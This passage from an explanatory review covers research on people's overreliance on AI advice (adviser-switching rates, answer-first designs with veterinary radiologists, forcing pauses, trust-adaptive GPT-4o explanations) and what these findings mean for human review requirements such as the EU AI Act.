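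Even with the figure in front of them, people switched to the worst adviser's guess in 13.6% of cases. These switches look like mistakes, because an adviser that is right 20% of the time does worse than chance when there are three contestants. If its errors fall evenly on the other two, each of them is twice as likely to be the honest one as the contestant it picks. However, participants also knew that exactly one of the adviser's five guesses was right. They switched on about 0.7 transcripts each, so some may have been trying to identify the correct guess.

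Nobody can give users a figure this precise in practice. The figure was the AI's accuracy on the same transcripts that participants were judging, whereas the figures available in practice come from past cases and may not hold for new ones. A wrong figure can do harm, as when Rastogi and colleagues told people that a 60% accurate AI was 85% accurate. Even a correct figure doesn't show which recommendations are wrong.

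### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they first look at the evidence without it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a disease. Some saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The others had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the assessment and could then revise it.

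Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's assessment agreed with it less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. They rarely revised their diagnoses after seeing that the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its assessment from the start gained little from this because they also accepted more of its mistakes. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made very little difference.

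Answering first took no extra time, which surprised the researchers. But radiologists who did so found the AI less useful, and they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, although a disagreement is a good reason to ask. The experiment had only 19 participants, too few to measure the size of any of these effects precisely.

People still defer to a machine when they answer before seeing its recommendation. Every judge-advisor experiment has participants answer first, and those in the drone experiments still switched in more than half of the disagreements. They might have switched more often if they had seen the robot's answer straight away.

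### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think about a problem before they accept advice. Some ask people for their own answer first, while others show the AI's answer only on request or make people wait for it. Fogliato and colleagues report that people in this study relied less on wrong advice when they answered first. They also report that cognitive forcing in general has improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but has made decisions take longer.

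More recent experiments suggest that whether an intervention works depends on its details. Showing advice only on request does little if people usually request it, and in the film trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues they usually did, even with money at stake. Extra time alone also made little difference in Rastogi and colleagues' larger experiment.

*Adjust for Trust*, the 2025 paper that measured how often people switch to an AI's answer, includes a test of two kinds of pause. Lay people answered science questions with help from an AI and regularly rated their trust in it. When their trust was low, some saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the AI's answer appeared. This did little to reduce inappropriate reliance, which combines overreliance and underreliance. When trust was high, some participants saw the answer at once but were asked to consider it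 carefully and had to wait ten seconds before responding. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their accuracy.

The second pause may have worked better because people could use it to compare the AI's answer with their own, while during the first they had nothing new to consider. The pauses also had different purposes, as the first had to make people more willing to accept correct advice and the second had to make them less willing to accept wrong advice. An experiment that used both pauses at the same level of trust could separate these explanations.

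### Changing the advice to suit people's trust

The pauses were part of a larger project to adapt an AI's behaviour to the user's trust. The participants were lay people and doctors. Each worked through 30 problems in the usual judge-advisor steps, saw the AI's stated confidence, and learned the correct answer each time. They rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every problem. A program simulated the AI and decided at random whether each recommendation would be right.

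The 20 doctors in the first part of the project chose among four possible diagnoses for fictional patients. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the right recommendations that contradicted their own diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% otherwise.

These figures are also unusually direct evidence that people follow machines they have just rated poorly. The doctors with low trust accepted 32% of the right diagnoses that contradicted their first answers. They had rated this particular AI before making the decision, so they can't have lowered their rating to fit it. But some of them may have recognised the right diagnosis once the AI named it, and so relied partly on their own knowledge. The experiment also had few doctors, and those whose trust was often low count for more in the figures.

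To correct for these tendencies, the researchers had GPT-4o write two kinds of explanation. When a participant's trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its recommendation, and the participant had to wait 15 seconds before answering. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. Separate groups received either no explanations or explanations every time they and the AI disagreed.

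| Change compared with no explanations | Reasons for the advice, when trust was low | Reasons against it, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted kind of error | Underreliance fell by 13–31% | Overreliance fell by 10–23% |
| Both kinds of error together | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final answers | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The ranges cover the doctors and two groups of lay people, one of which used an AI that overstated its confidence. The total number of reliance errors also fell, so the explanations did more than replace one kind of error with the other. Giving explanations every time worked less well. Always giving supporting explanations even made the doctors less accurate, perhaps because people saw more misleading explanations and stopped trusting them.

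These results come only from disagreements at the relevant level of trust, and the benefits were generally smaller across all disagreements. The comparison between groups is also less secure because the explanations could change how much people later trusted the AI. Although the researchers assigned people to groups at random, those with low trust in one group may therefore have differed from those with low trust in another.

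The method would be hard to use outside an experiment because it relied on people reporting their trust in the AI after every problem and learning the right answer each time. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but the estimates were especially poor at detecting very high or very low trust.

A more basic problem is that the method responds to low trust by presenting arguments for the machine's advice. This made sense for AIs that were right about 64% to 71% of the time on the science questions, but if a machine deserves distrust, the method would still give users reasons to follow it. The researchers mention a related problem, that high trust may be fine if the machine is much more accurate than the user. They suggest comparing trust with the machine's real accuracy instead. A designer would then need to know that accuracy, and could also tell users what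 it is.

### What this means for human review

Many rules on AI rely on people to catch its mistakes. Vicente and Matute note that the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act calls for human oversight in high-risk areas, and that the EU's data protection law restricts decisions made by automated systems alone. They also cite legal scholars who object that current rules don't define adequate oversight or the skills a reviewer needs.

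A reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and its reviewer, working alone, is right in 70% of them. Suppose also that when they disagree, the reviewer switches to the machine's answer at the rates calculated earlier from the first drone experiment, which were 53% after a right first answer and 72% after a wrong one. The reviewer will initially disagree with 70 of the machine's 100 errors and correct 33 of them by keeping their first answer. They will also initially disagree with 270 of its 900 right recommendations and wrongly overrule 76 of them.

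| Approximate result for 1,000 cases | Machine errors caught | Right recommendations overruled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Reviewer with the rates above | 33 | 76 | 857 |
| Switches half as often in both situations | 51 | 173 | 778 |
| Switches half as often only when the machine is wrong | 51 | 76 | 875 |

The third row shows the effect of a remedy that only made the reviewer more sceptical. The reviewer would catch more of the machine's errors, as the rule is meant to ensure, but would also make far more errors of their own. A remedy that improved the reviewer's judgment, as in the last row, would be much better, though this reviewer would still do worse than the machine alone.

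Review can still be worthwhile in such a case if the machine's errors are more harmful than the reviewer's. With the original rates, the reviewer overrules about 2.3 correct recommendations for each error they catch, so catching an error has to prevent more than about 2.3 times the harm that overruling a correct recommendation causes. Reviewers are also more useful if they know something the machine doesn't, such as a fact about a patient that isn't in the records.

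Rule-makers can't assume that reviewers will overrule a machine just because they know it makes mistakes. In the third tissue experiment, 85% of the people who had been warned said they noticed errors, and on average they estimated the AI's error rate at 20%, close to the true 17%. They still got about a third of the images wrong when the AI was wrong, although people working without it found the task easy.

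Regulators could ask organisations to show that their reviewers catch mistakes. An organisation could mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work, some with right recommendations and some with wrong ones, and count how often the reviewers accept or overrule each kind. It could test a warning, an accuracy figure or a pause the same way before relying on it.
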